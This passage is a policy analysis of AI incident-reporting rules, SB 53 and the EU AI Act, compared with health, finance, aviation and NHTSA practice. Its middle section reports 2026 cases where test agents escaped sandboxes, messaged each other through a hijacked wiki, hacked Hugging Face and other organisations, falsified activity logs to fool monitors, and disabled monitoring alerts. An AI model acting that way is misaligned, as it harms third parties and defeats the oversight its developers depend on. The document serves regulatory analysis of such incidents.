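2. Does a legal exclusion apply, such as one for military use?
3. Did the incident involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, theft of model weights or loss of the developer's control? If so, escalate at once, whether or not anyone has been harmed.
4. Does it share a root cause with earlier incidents? If so, assess them together.
5. What kind of harm occurred, and did it reach level 4 or 5 on a five-level severity scale?
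6. Does containing it require international coordination?
7. Will permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness other systems or countries may share?

The answers lead to one of three results: "escalate" if the incident needs international coordination, "alert" if countries should share information or offer support, and "discard" if it needs no international response. Gomez and colleagues applied the process to ten documented incidents, asking what evidence was available at each step. They then varied details, such as the number of countries affected, to see when the result would change.

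| Incident | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-linked hackers' use of Claude Code for espionage | Escalate | Immediate escalation |
| Non-consensual sexualized images made with Grok | Escalate | Severity of the grouped cases |
| Exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Alert | Near miss |
| Psychological harm from chatbots | Escalate | Severity of the grouped cases |
| Coding agent that publicly targeted a software maintainer | Alert | Wider risk without severe harm |
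| Alleged ricin plot in India | Discard | AI involvement unconfirmed |
| Israeli military's use of AI to identify targets | Discard | Military exclusion |
| OpenAI's alleged failure to warn police about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard | AI did not cause the harm |
| Influence campaigns funded by Russian military intelligence | Escalate | Shared cause, cross-border spread, irreversibility |
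| Russian-linked websites planting disinformation in AI training data | Escalate | Shared cause, cross-border spread, irreversibility |

The framework classified five incidents as "escalate", two as "alert" and three as "discard". It worked best on sudden, severe events in which AI had an identifiable role, such as the espionage campaign.

This is weak evidence that the framework is accurate. Nobody had independently decided which incidents deserved escalation, so Gomez and colleagues judged their design by their own view of the right answer. They acknowledge that other assessors might have decided differently. Even if all ten results were correct and the incidents were a random sample, the true error rate could be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. The sample was not random, and the two Russian cases share an entry in the public AI Incident Database. The sample also included no clearly trivial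 incidents, so it cannot be used to estimate how many false alarms the framework would produce.

Two of the five escalations look doubtful given the paper's own findings. Gomez and colleagues report that the Grok images and the psychological harm passed the severity test after they grouped individual cases. But neither reached level 4 in any single category when they applied the scale's numerical descriptions. Both scored level 3 in several categories, and the framework has no way to combine categories, so on a strict reading neither should have passed.

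The ricin case shows a different problem, which is the order of the steps. Weapons assistance is supposed to trigger escalation before anyone is harmed, but the assessor considers it only after establishing that AI played a part. Indian authorities had not confirmed that it did, and the accused already had some knowledge of toxicology, so discarding the case may have been right. But early in an investigation, nobody may know whether a suspect used a chatbot, and an oversight body that follows this order could drop the case when quickly asking the developer would be most useful.

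The study also tested whether incidents need an international response, which is a separate question from whether a developer should report them to its own regulator. A case the study discarded could still deserve a national investigation. For reporting rules, the paper's explanation of how incidents are missed is more useful than its ten results, because anyone can check it directly against the laws.

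### How the rules let incidents through

Gomez and colleagues argue that a reporting rule depends on three layers: data, definitions and triggers. Data determine who can detect what. Definitions settle what counts as an incident and how to score the harm. Triggers are the thresholds and decision rules that make someone act. Nobody can score a harm that hasn't been defined, and a harm without a score can't cross a threshold. Improving the trigger doesn't help when the definition or the data are missing.

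They identify four patterns in current rules that lead to under-detection. One is requiring confirmed harm before developers must report risks that need to be caught earlier. If a thief copies a model's weights, the developer may discover the theft within hours, but any injury will happen elsewhere, perhaps months later, and the police or hospital that sees it may not know that AI was involved. SB 53 requires the developer to report the theft only if it "results in death or bodily injury", which the developer is badly placed to know.

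Gomez and colleagues say that only SB 53's category for deceptive models currently applies without confirmed harm. That is roughly true of the two statutes, although some infringements of fundamental rights also qualify. The EU's code goes further by requiring companies that follow it to report cybersecurity breaches within five days.

The paper makes some parts of SB 53 look narrower than they are and others broader. It makes the reporting requirement look too narrow by presenting 50 casualties and $1 billion in damage as the thresholds for reporting. In the statute, those figures define a catastrophic risk, so they apply fully to only one of the four kinds of incident and indirectly to incidents involving deceptive models. A developer that loses control of a model must report the incident if even one person is injured.

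Gomez and colleagues describe SB 53's reporting rule for stolen weights as broader than it is. They write that a theft qualifies if it results in death, bodily injury or property damage. But the wording about property is not in the law's reporting chapter. It comes from the whistleblower chapter, where the definition helps determine which employees the law protects. If thieves used stolen weights to cause $500 million in property damage and nobody was hurt, the developer would not have to report the theft. This correction strengthens the paper's main complaint about confirmed harm.

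Incidents are also judged one at a time, and neither law requires a developer to add up small ones with a common cause. One fake sexual image might score 2 or 3 on the severity scale, but Grok produced about 6,700 such images an hour at its peak. SB 53 uses the phrase "a single incident" only in its definition of catastrophic risk, but the rest of the law has no rule for grouping incidents either.

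Some legal terms are also too vague to measure. To apply the EU's clause on fundamental rights, a developer would have to list every relevant obligation, decide what infringes each one and work out how an infringement would show up in its data. "Serious harm" to health has no agreed measure either. The figures in California's SB 53 are clear but exclude a wide range of harms below them. Gomez and colleagues misread where the thresholds apply, but they are right that the law would probably not cover a cyber breach that affects 10,000 users and causes documented psychological harm.

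The remaining pattern is the standing condition, an ongoing harm that event-based rules hardly cover. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or around 500,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT did not necessarily cause their condition, and it may be impossible to tell whether any one conversation did. The incident has no clear start date from which to count a 15-day deadline. If an ongoing harm counts as an incident, the duty to report never ends, and if it doesn't, the regulator gets no report. Changing the threshold won't solve this, because the procedure is built around events.

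### What health, finance and aviation do differently

Gomez and colleagues borrow remedies from older fields for each type of missed signal. One field is public health, where the World Health Organization's rules require countries to report even a single case of certain diseases, such as smallpox and SARS. As an equivalent for AI, they propose immediately escalating cases of weapons assistance, stolen model weights and loss of control.

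The comparison works well for the theft of model weights, which is rare and which a developer can often confirm, but less well for weapons assistance. A laboratory can test for smallpox, but people may disagree about whether a chatbot's answer gave real help. If a developer handled a billion conversations a week and its detector wrongly flagged one in a million, the regulator would receive 1,000 false alarms a week under an automatic reporting rule. Someone would have to check the flags first, and the developer would need to define real help for that check.

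The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which governs technology failures at financial firms, is the model for handling small incidents with a shared cause. It requires firms to group incidents that have the same root cause. Its thresholds are also low enough for ordinary failures to reach. They include more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients, more than 24 hours of disruption, two or more member states, and more than €100,000 in losses. The paper's example of a breach affecting 10,000 people would meet the user threshold only if those people made up more than 10% of the firm's users.

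Grouping is harder in AI because related incidents may involve several companies. A bank can see its own outages, but no single developer can see all of a campaign that uses four companies' chatbots. Sharing data between developers would help, but not in every case. Intelligence agencies, journalists and independent auditors uncovered the Russian influence campaigns, and Gomez and colleagues conclude that even perfect data from all developers would not have revealed the pattern.

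Aviation requires investigations of near misses, on the principle that they should not assign blame. No binding AI law requires near-miss reports. That leaves out cases like Moltbook, where security researchers got into an exposed database in under three minutes and obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens. The harm was modest, but criminals could have done far more with the same access. Neither California nor the EU has fully adopted the no-blame principle. California keeps reports confidential, and the European Commission does not treat them as admissions, but both can still penalize a developer for what they find.

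Banking offers the best model for reporting ongoing conditions. Banks track fraud losses against a normal level and escalate when losses exceed a set tolerance. The Bank of England similarly requires firms to decide in advance how much disruption to an important service would be intolerable. For AI, regulators and developers would agree on categories of harm, measure the harm in each continuously, and then set the levels that trigger a report.

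A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users would provide enough data. With about 700 million users, random variation in a rate of 0.07% would be only about 0.0001 percentage points, so even a rise to 0.071% would stand out. Measuring the same thing each time is harder. A new method for detecting signs of psychosis could change the rate far more than any real change in users' health. Developers also measure different things. Anthropic, for instance, looked for conversations that could severely disempower the user. It found them in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations, and the share rose between late 2024 and late 2025.

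A tolerance can also make an existing harm seem normal. If regulators take today's rate as the baseline, they treat half a million people a week as acceptable, and developers have to report only an increase. A tolerance based on the rate would also miss increases caused by user growth. If ChatGPT's user base grew by half and the rate stayed the same, 250,000 more people a week would show these signs without triggering a report. Regulators would need to track both the rate and the number of people, and decide separately whether the starting level is acceptable.

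### The case for narrow definitions

One practical reason to keep reporting rules narrow is the work each report creates for regulators. California's Office of Emergency Services has to review every incident report from developers, so a broader definition would take up more staff time even if the additional reports were trivial. Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, a national authority has to take appropriate measures within seven days of being notified. If thousands of minor incidents qualified, officials would either miss that deadline or treat it as a formality.

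Broad rules also encourage companies to file reports to protect themselves legally. A large developer in California risks a penalty of up to $1 million for failing to report an incident, while the law sets no penalty for reporting too much in good faith. If the definition were vague, a careful lawyer would advise reporting everything, and the few important reports would be harder to find. Under a narrow definition, however, a company can record why an event fell just outside it and lawfully not report the event.

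Reporting also raises concerns about trade secrets and security. A useful report on a near miss might explain how someone got around a model's safeguards, which would help other attackers if it leaked. The legislature gave a similar reason for keeping SB 53 reports out of public records. Confidentiality addresses much of this risk without narrowing the definition, but it makes mistakes harder to find because researchers and journalists can't check which reports the office set aside.

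These arguments are strongest for harms that occur in huge numbers of conversations, where regular statistics would be more useful than individual reports. They are much weaker for stolen weights, because such thefts should be rare and the developer may be the only one who knows about them. A first report needs only a few lines and would take the state very little effort to handle, even if the thief never used the model.

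## How governments handled the 2026 break-ins by AI agents

In 2026, AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own, got out of tests their developers were running and broke into other organisations' computers. Authorities on both sides of the Atlantic had to decide how to respond. As far as the public record shows, nobody was physically hurt, and under California's reporting rules that mattered more than anything else about the events.

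### Who noticed the break-ins

In the earliest case, which began in the spring, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and used it for about two months to pass messages to one another, leaving roughly 18,000 posts. Outside researchers found the posts, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September, and Reuters reported that its leaders had known about it for weeks.

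The break-in at Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, during a test of the AI models' hacking skills. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face detected the intrusion, shut it down and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI said on 21 July that its models were responsible. According to the California Attorney General's later lawsuit, *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI said it realised that it had lost control of the models only after Hugging Face told it about the attack.

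Other developers then disclosed their own incidents. On 30 July Anthropic said that its Claude models had hacked into three organisations during cybersecurity tests. CNN published *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* in August 2026, and The Indian Express published *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* in September.

In October, Anthropic told the US government about incidents it had discovered in late September. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that an Anthropic model had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website, 19 of them in August. The department processed none. An Anthropic model had also sent a false homicide tip to police in Philadelphia.

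| Authority | First known contact with the events | First formal step | Legal footing |
|---|---|---|---|
| European AI Office | Private briefing before OpenAI's announcement of 21 July | Information requests, from 24 August | AI Act |
| California Office of Emergency Services | By the hearing on 10 August | None announced | SB 53 |
| California Attorney General | After the July break-in | Subpoenas, then a lawsuit on 16 November | Unfair competition and public nuisance laws |
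| US Federal Trade Commission | Inquiry opened in the summer | Subpoenas on 14 October | Consumer protection law |
| White House Super Intelligence Force | Anthropic's disclosure on 9 October | Demand for incident reports the same day | None stated |

### What METR could and could not check

Much of the public evidence about the Hugging Face attack comes from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access only because OpenAI agreed. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI between 29 July and 16 August. They worked from about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free credits for running OpenAI's models.

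OpenAI limited METR's investigation to 26 June to 13 July. This excluded the unauthorized message boards that agents had been using in training since May, and the compromise of OpenAI's own systems, which continued after 13 July. METR also agreed not to assess the company's safeguards, the extent of the security compromise or the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. OpenAI could redact anything non-public, although METR says it noted every redaction important to its conclusions. The transcripts were so long that METR delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which it says are often unreliable. METR also acknowledges that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators influenced some of its drafting decisions.

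METR's report is good evidence of what the agents did but contains very little about what OpenAI's staff knew and when. A regulator needs that information to apply a deadline that runs from discovery. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. METR writes only that OpenAI described the message boards as going back to May, which staff may have worked out afterwards.

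### The break-in under SB 53

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. He was almost certainly right about three of the four kinds of incident the law covers.

The first kind of reportable incident is unauthorized access to a model's weights. METR's main findings do not include any such access, but the extent of the compromise was outside METR's remit. The attorney general says that agents gained administrator-level access to critical OpenAI systems. Even a theft of weights would have been reportable only if it led to death or bodily injury.

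The same condition rules out the loss-of-control category. OpenAI had clearly lost control of its agents. It meant to keep them isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages and about 700 joined the attack. If the loss of control had injured one person, OpenAI would have had to report it.

The known harm is too small for the law's catastrophic harm category. The law's list of dangerous conduct includes a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, which fairly describes what happened. But neither METR's main findings nor the attorney general's opening allegations include harm anywhere near the law's thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

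The fourth category, deception, is much harder to dismiss. It applies when a frontier model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

In at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, METR found clear evidence that an agent had falsified its activity log to show one command while a different one ran. METR expects the real share to be somewhat higher because its automated search missed some cases. All the falsification it found was on a small scale. In one trial, for example, an agent made a harmless command appear to return the word "SPOOFTEST".

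OpenAI's best argument would be that the agents were trying to fool the automated program that scored the test, not a human. That program was the target whenever the agents explained the tampering in their written reasoning, although the tampering could not have affected the score because the program did not check the logs. If "monitoring" means watching for misbehaviour, fooling a scoring program may not count as damaging it. However, the program was part of OpenAI's own test, and investigators later used the falsified logs to reconstruct the attack, so falsifying them damaged the monitoring whatever the agents' purpose was.

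The law's exclusion for evaluations is a weaker defence than press coverage suggested. KQED writes that the law "expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running", and Mission Local describes the reporting duty in similar terms. But the exclusion applies only to the deception category, and only when the test was designed to elicit the deception. OpenAI was testing whether its models could exploit software flaws, and it had switched off the filters that normally stop them from doing so, so the test was designed to elicit hacking rather than the falsifying of logs.

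The remaining question is whether the deception demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk, and the law doesn't say how large an increase is material. One argument against reporting is that the falsified entries were trials and the attack would probably have gone much the same way without them. The argument for reporting is that hundreds of agents were carrying out a real intrusion while some of them developed and shared tools for disguising their actions. It would make little sense to delay reporting until someone used such tools to hide something worse.

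Snow also spoke before most of this evidence was public. METR examined its fullest set of transcripts on 15 and 16 August and published its findings on 26 August. If OpenAI learned of the falsified logs only at that stage, its 15 days to report them had not started when the hearing took place. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services later told Mission Local that the legislature never meant SB 53 to cover all cybersecurity incidents at AI companies, which is true but doesn't address the falsified logs.

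A later disclosure may fit the deception category better. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it had deployed internally were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). This case may fit better because the target was the monitoring itself and the agents were in ordinary internal use, not in a test designed to elicit deception. Reports under SB 53 are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI filed one. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said at that hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with the law.

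### The attorney general's lawsuit

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, began investigating after the Hugging Face attack and used subpoenas to demand information, according to Huo (2026) in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*. He did not need an incident report to do so. He sued OpenAI on 16 November.

The complaint cites two general laws. Section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. Section 3494 of the Civil Code lets public officials sue to stop a public nuisance, which is roughly an unreasonable interference with the safety or property of a whole community. Neither law has a compute threshold or requires a bodily injury.

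Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising that it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight. He also alleges that the tests endanger anyone with a computer connected to the internet. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, he says, OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment. He says the company also ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. He wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices, impose civil penalties and make the company give up profits from the practices he calls risky.

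The allegations are unproven, and the nuisance claim looks like the harder one to win, because a single break-in does not obviously interfere with the whole public. Bonta argues that the Hugging Face break-in was not an isolated case. He lists similar attacks that OpenAI and others have since identified, on code databases, informational websites and foreign government databases that hold health information. OpenAI says that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office.

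The lawsuit revealed that OpenAI had admitted to the attorney general's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta says that the company refused to give details of all the incidents and answered his subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. If the break-in had been reportable under SB 53, OpenAI would have owed the state a basic account by 5 August at the latest, which the attorney general was still trying to get in mid-November.

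### What the Commission knew and what it asked

European Commission officials told reporters on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both briefed the Commission privately before the incidents became public, according to Foo, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. This seems to contradict Brando Benifei's complaint that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post, but Benifei sits in the European Parliament and may not have known about a private briefing to the Commission. The officials also gave no dates for the briefings. Hugging Face had already announced the attack on 16 July, so OpenAI may have told the Commission about its own role only shortly before 21 July.

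Accounts of the formal requests that followed are harder to reconcile:

- Mätzler dates the AI Office's first requests to model providers to 24 August.
- Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, said on 9 October that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, adds that she named no companies when she mentioned the requests again in Dublin on 14 October. She described them there as covering security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used.
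- Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that same day that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the break-ins. The AI Office had sent both companies requests after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).
- Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, dates the requests to the two companies to October. Citing Bloomberg, she says that the Commission wanted more detail on the breaches and on whether they had affected organisations based in the EU.

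The Commission most likely sent general questions to several leading developers in August and narrower ones later to the two companies whose agents had broken out. But it may have sent only one set of questions, which the press found out about in October. Both companies had replied by early December, when a Commission spokesperson said it was assessing their answers.

The wiki incident was handled more formally. About two weeks after the case became public, the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report but refused to say when. The date matters because the AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the agents had occupied the wiki in the spring. The duty already applied in the spring, but the AI Office could not enforce it until August.

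It is also unclear which rule OpenAI filed the report under. Nobody has shown that the wiki takeover caused measurable harm, so none of the deadlines in the EU's code of practice clearly applied. The Next Web calls the filing the first serious incident report since enforcement began. That suggests OpenAI handled the more damaging attack on Hugging Face through briefings and filed a formal report only for the milder wiki takeover.

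The code's deadlines bind only companies that have signed it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed and Meta has not, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*. If the same break-in happened at Meta, the company would have to meet only the Act's vaguer standard.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. The Commission said publicly that it had "only sent requests for information".

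### Whether the AI Act covers unreleased models

A formal investigation would have to settle whether the AI Act covers the break-ins. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on a model before its developer places it on the market or puts it into service. The break-ins happened during tests, and OpenAI says the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was an internal research model that it never released.

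Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. In his view, its drafters never envisaged agents escaping from tests, and it would be "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escape as the developer putting the agent into service.

An anonymous Commission official accepted part of this, saying, "We won't enforce in the testing phase." But the official argued that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face, which operates globally. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

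The comparison makes a good case for having a rule, but it doesn't show that the Act contains one. Even if the research exemption doesn't apply, the duties in Article 55 apply to models on the market, and an escaped research model may have effects in the EU without its developer having offered it there. The exemption excludes testing in real-world conditions, but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside the laboratory, and OpenAI did not plan to test its agents on Hugging Face.

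The Commission has a better argument based on how developers manage risk. Article 55 requires providers of systemic-risk models to assess and reduce risks from development as well as use. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists loss of control and cyber offence among those risks. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

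That argument would be strongest for GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part in the attack. OpenAI described the more capable model as "pre-release", which implies that GPT-5.6 Sol was already available. If OpenAI was selling GPT-5.6 Sol in the EU by early July, it had Article 55 duties for that model, and the Commission could ask whether those duties covered running it with its safeguards off. OpenAI could reply that its duties for one model don't extend to another that it never sold, and that its testing is exempt anyway. The Commission seems to have a reasonable case on the released model but a weak one on the internal model, which METR found was the main one involved.

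The AI Office did not have to settle any of this before sending questions. Under the triage rule, even a modest chance that the Act applies justifies a request for documents, though a fine needs a much stronger basis.

### Washington and London

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, opened an inquiry into AI companies in the summer and sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October. The agency confirmed this, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Curi (2026) reports in *Scoop* that each subpoena ran to more than 50 pages and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. Because the FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices, it can compare what a company told customers with what happened in its tests, without having to decide whether a model was on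 the market.

The White House responded more abruptly. On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed its latest incidents to the Super Intelligence Force, a new group of senior officials. The same day, the group announced that all AI companies must immediately report incidents involving their models. "This notification and remediation process is not optional," its leaders said. They named no penalty and cited only a memorandum of understanding with the leading laboratories as the basis for the requirement. The group started work in mid-October, as Stan reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026).

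On paper this is the broadest reporting duty anywhere, since it has no compute threshold, injury condition or exemption for research. It also doesn't define an incident, so a company that took it literally might report every agent that strayed outside its instructions. It states no consequence for a company that reports nothing. Members of Congress had also demanded records from OpenAI, with little success according to Mission Local.

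Britain had no comparable legal power. Testers at its AI Security Institute reported a separate incident involving a Claude model, but the institute could not order either company to explain itself. Such powers would come only with the clause the government tabled in October.

### Changing California's rules

OpenAI has publicly called for SB 53 to be stronger, even though its leaders opposed SB 1047, a stricter bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both, believes SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face break-in. He is probably right. That bill would have required reports of a model acting on its own, or of a critical failure of controls, if the event demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, even if no one was injured. OpenAI could still have disputed how much the risk had increased, which is the right question for deciding whether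 to require a report.

Newsom's office replied to such criticism by saying the state designed SB 53 to be updated. The only steps so far are advisory ones, namely the state report of 18 November and the Department of Technology's review of the law's definitions, due by 1 January 2027.

If legislators had made a small amendment, removing the injury condition from the category for loss of control, OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face break-in within 15 days of discovering it. The number of reports would probably be manageable, although the usual objection is that officials would receive too many trivial ones. OpenAI admitted to about 80 losses of control, and NHTSA's eight screeners received about four times that many complaints in a day. Developers might count more or fewer incidents once a legal duty depended on the number, so the law would need to define loss of control.

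### Which responses were misses

California failed to get a report on the Hugging Face break-in. The Office of Emergency Services did not act on public evidence of the break-in, which the attorney general later found serious enough for a lawsuit. Most of the blame lies with the legislature, which chose the injury condition. The office bears a smaller share because it could have asked OpenAI about the falsified logs once METR published its findings, and there is no public sign that it did.

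The wiki was a worse failure, because no authority is known to have noticed the agents' 18,000 posts on a public website while they were writing them. Lowering a damage threshold would not have helped much, because the reporting rules rely on the developer to notice an incident and decide that something strange but apparently harmless is worth reporting. Members of the AI Act's scientific panel warned Virkkunen in October that many incidents may go unreported. The EU eventually received a report, but the Commission has refused to give its date, so outsiders cannot tell how late it was.

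The AI Office learned of OpenAI's role in the Hugging Face break-in before the public did, but it had no enforcement powers at the time. It sent its first formal requests 22 days after gaining those powers. Informal contact worked well as an early warning but less well as a source of evidence, because the companies chose what to hand over and the office found it insufficient. Whether the office can now go further depends mainly on the law's research exemption.

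Relying on informal contact also distorts the official record. The AI Office knew about the RubyGems incident without a formal report, and it apparently learned of the Hugging Face incident the same way. Anyone who later counts the EU's serious incident reports to judge how often AI agents escape will therefore find the wiki incident but may miss the other two.

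## Crash reports and complaints about automated driving

NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, has thousands of crash reports about automated driving, while the authorities that dealt with the 2026 break-ins had only a handful of reports. NHTSA's difficulty is deciding when its reports show a defect.

The reports cover two kinds of system. A Level 2 driver-assistance system, such as Tesla's Autopilot or its more capable Full Self-Driving (FSD), steers, accelerates and brakes while a human driver supervises. An automated driving system, such as the one in a Waymo robotaxi, needs no driver. Defects in Level 2 systems have been harder to recognise because a crash can always be blamed on the human driver.

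### What comes in

Staff in the NHTSA division responsible for each manufacturer read owners' complaints daily, according to *Risk-Based Processes for Safety Defect Analysis and Management of Recalls* (2020), the agency's public account of its procedures. Manufacturers also file early-warning data every quarter, including claims of death or injury, warranty claims, and field reports in which employees or dealers describe a failure. Much of this data arrives as totals sorted by component, which helps identify parts that break but is less useful when all the parts work and the software lets the driver stop paying attention.

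Since June 2021 the agency's Standing General Order has also required companies to report certain crashes. According to Mondaq's *NHTSA to propose rule codifying crash reporting requirements for automated driving*, companies must report a crash if the system was on within 30 seconds of it and the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital, involved a vulnerable road user such as a pedestrian, or set off an airbag.

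The order has been an important source of crash reports for NHTSA's investigations. When NHTSA closed its main Autopilot investigation in 2024, it counted 467 relevant crashes. Owner complaints covered 12 of them and early-warning claims of death or injury covered 10, while 421 appeared in reports under the order or in the media. (Some crashes appeared in more than one source.) None of the nine crashes in a later investigation of FSD came from complaints or early-warning claims.

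An amendment that took effect on 16 June 2025 "significantly eases" some crash-reporting duties, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*. Companies now have five days instead of one to report a serious crash, and they no longer have to report a Level 2 crash if it would qualify only because a vehicle needed towing. Consumer Reports objected in *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* that the new version drops useful reports and does little about companies that under-report.

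The extra four days probably matter little for investigations that last years. Losing reports of milder crashes could matter more, because NHTSA looks for patterns. At most 45 of the 467 Autopilot crashes involved a recorded injury or death. Many of the others would still qualify for reporting because an airbag went off, but some would not.

The data also contain basic errors. NHTSA acknowledges that companies have reported driver-assistance systems as automated driving systems and vice versa, so even a simple count by system type needs checking.

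### The severity and frequency matrix

Screeners first discard anything outside the defects office's remit, such as complaints about upholstery, bicycles or road surfaces. Statisticians look for outliers in the early-warning data, much as drug regulators do with reports of side effects. Investigators then group related reports into an "issue" and rate it on a matrix. NHTSA publishes a generic version:

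| Can a driver notice the fault? | Likely injury | Frequency 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly or not at all | Severe or fatal | Yellow | Red | Red | Red | Red |
| Poorly or not at all | Moderate | Green | Yellow | Red | Red | Red |
| Reasonably well | Severe or fatal | Green | Green | Yellow | Red | Red |
| Reasonably well | Moderate | Green | Green | Green | Yellow | Red |
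| Not considered | Minor | Green | Green | Green | Green | Yellow |

The investigation of FSD in poor visibility is a good example. In October 2024 NHTSA had four reports of Teslas crashing in conditions such as sun glare, fog or dust while FSD was on. One crash had killed a pedestrian, so the likely injury is "severe or fatal". The agency estimated that about 2.4 million cars had FSD, which gives roughly 1.7 crashes per million cars. NHTSA does not publish the thresholds between frequency levels, but suppose this is level 1.

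The result then depends on whether a driver can notice the fault. NHTSA's definition refers to warning lights, odd noises and strange handling that a typical driver would notice. The alleged defect is that FSD doesn't detect when its cameras can't see, so it doesn't warn the driver. If the missing warning means detectability is poor, the issue is yellow, or red if the frequency rises to level 2. But a driver can see fog, and if that counts as noticing the fault, the issue is green at either frequency.

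NHTSA's generic matrix was developed for defects such as failing brakes and leaking fuel lines, which drivers detect fairly reliably. A driver-assistance system can make its driver less attentive, so treating an alert driver as the safeguard ignores part of the problem. NHTSA revises its matrices, has separate ones for particular hazards, and did open the FSD investigation, but the generic version shows how much can depend on one judgement.

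### From evaluation to recall

A red score does not oblige NHTSA to investigate. The division chief takes the issue to a weekly "Hot Issues" meeting, and the office's director decides. An investigation then proceeds in steps:

1. In a preliminary evaluation, investigators ask the manufacturer for technical information and records of similar incidents. The target is 120 days.
2. If they need more, they open an engineering analysis, with vehicle tests, surveys and questions to rival manufacturers. The office aims to finish within 365 days.
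3. If the evidence supports a defect and the manufacturer has not acted, a panel of agency experts may review the case before NHTSA sends a letter requesting a recall.
4. NHTSA can make a formal finding and order a recall, which the Justice Department can enforce in court.

Manufacturers usually recall the vehicles before the last step, and NHTSA may later open a recall query to check whether the remedy worked.

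Few issues even reach a preliminary evaluation. NHTSA reported 37 new investigations for 2019, so the 88 that the Inspector General reported as opened that year probably include cases already under way.

### What the auditors found

The Inspector General's May 2023 audit, *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process*, found that the defects office missed its own deadlines in 26 of 27 randomly sampled investigations from 2018 and 2019. Preliminary evaluations had been open for an average of 617 days and engineering analyses for 1,001. Eleven of the 27 investigations were still open when the auditors measured them, so their full durations were longer. In a smaller sample from 2021, seven of eight investigations were late, though preliminary evaluations were shorter, averaging 296 days.

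Staff blamed the delays on a surge in correspondence, management reviews and slow replies from manufacturers. They also told the auditors that rejections of public petitions took a long time because leaders wanted to word them tactfully.

The office was inconsistent as well as slow. Investigators had not recorded a matrix score in the issues database for 13 of 30 applicable investigations. The auditors also selected the two highest-priority issues in each of the five divisions. More than eight months later, the office was still reviewing five of these ten issues, including three rated red. The average age of the ten issues was 771 days.

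In one case NHTSA talked to the manufacturer, thought a fix was coming, and so decided not to investigate. Four months later the manufacturer could not recall the conversation and had done nothing. NHTSA accepted most of the audit's 12 recommendations but refused to write a standard procedure for negotiating with manufacturers, saying its existing procedures and training were sufficient.

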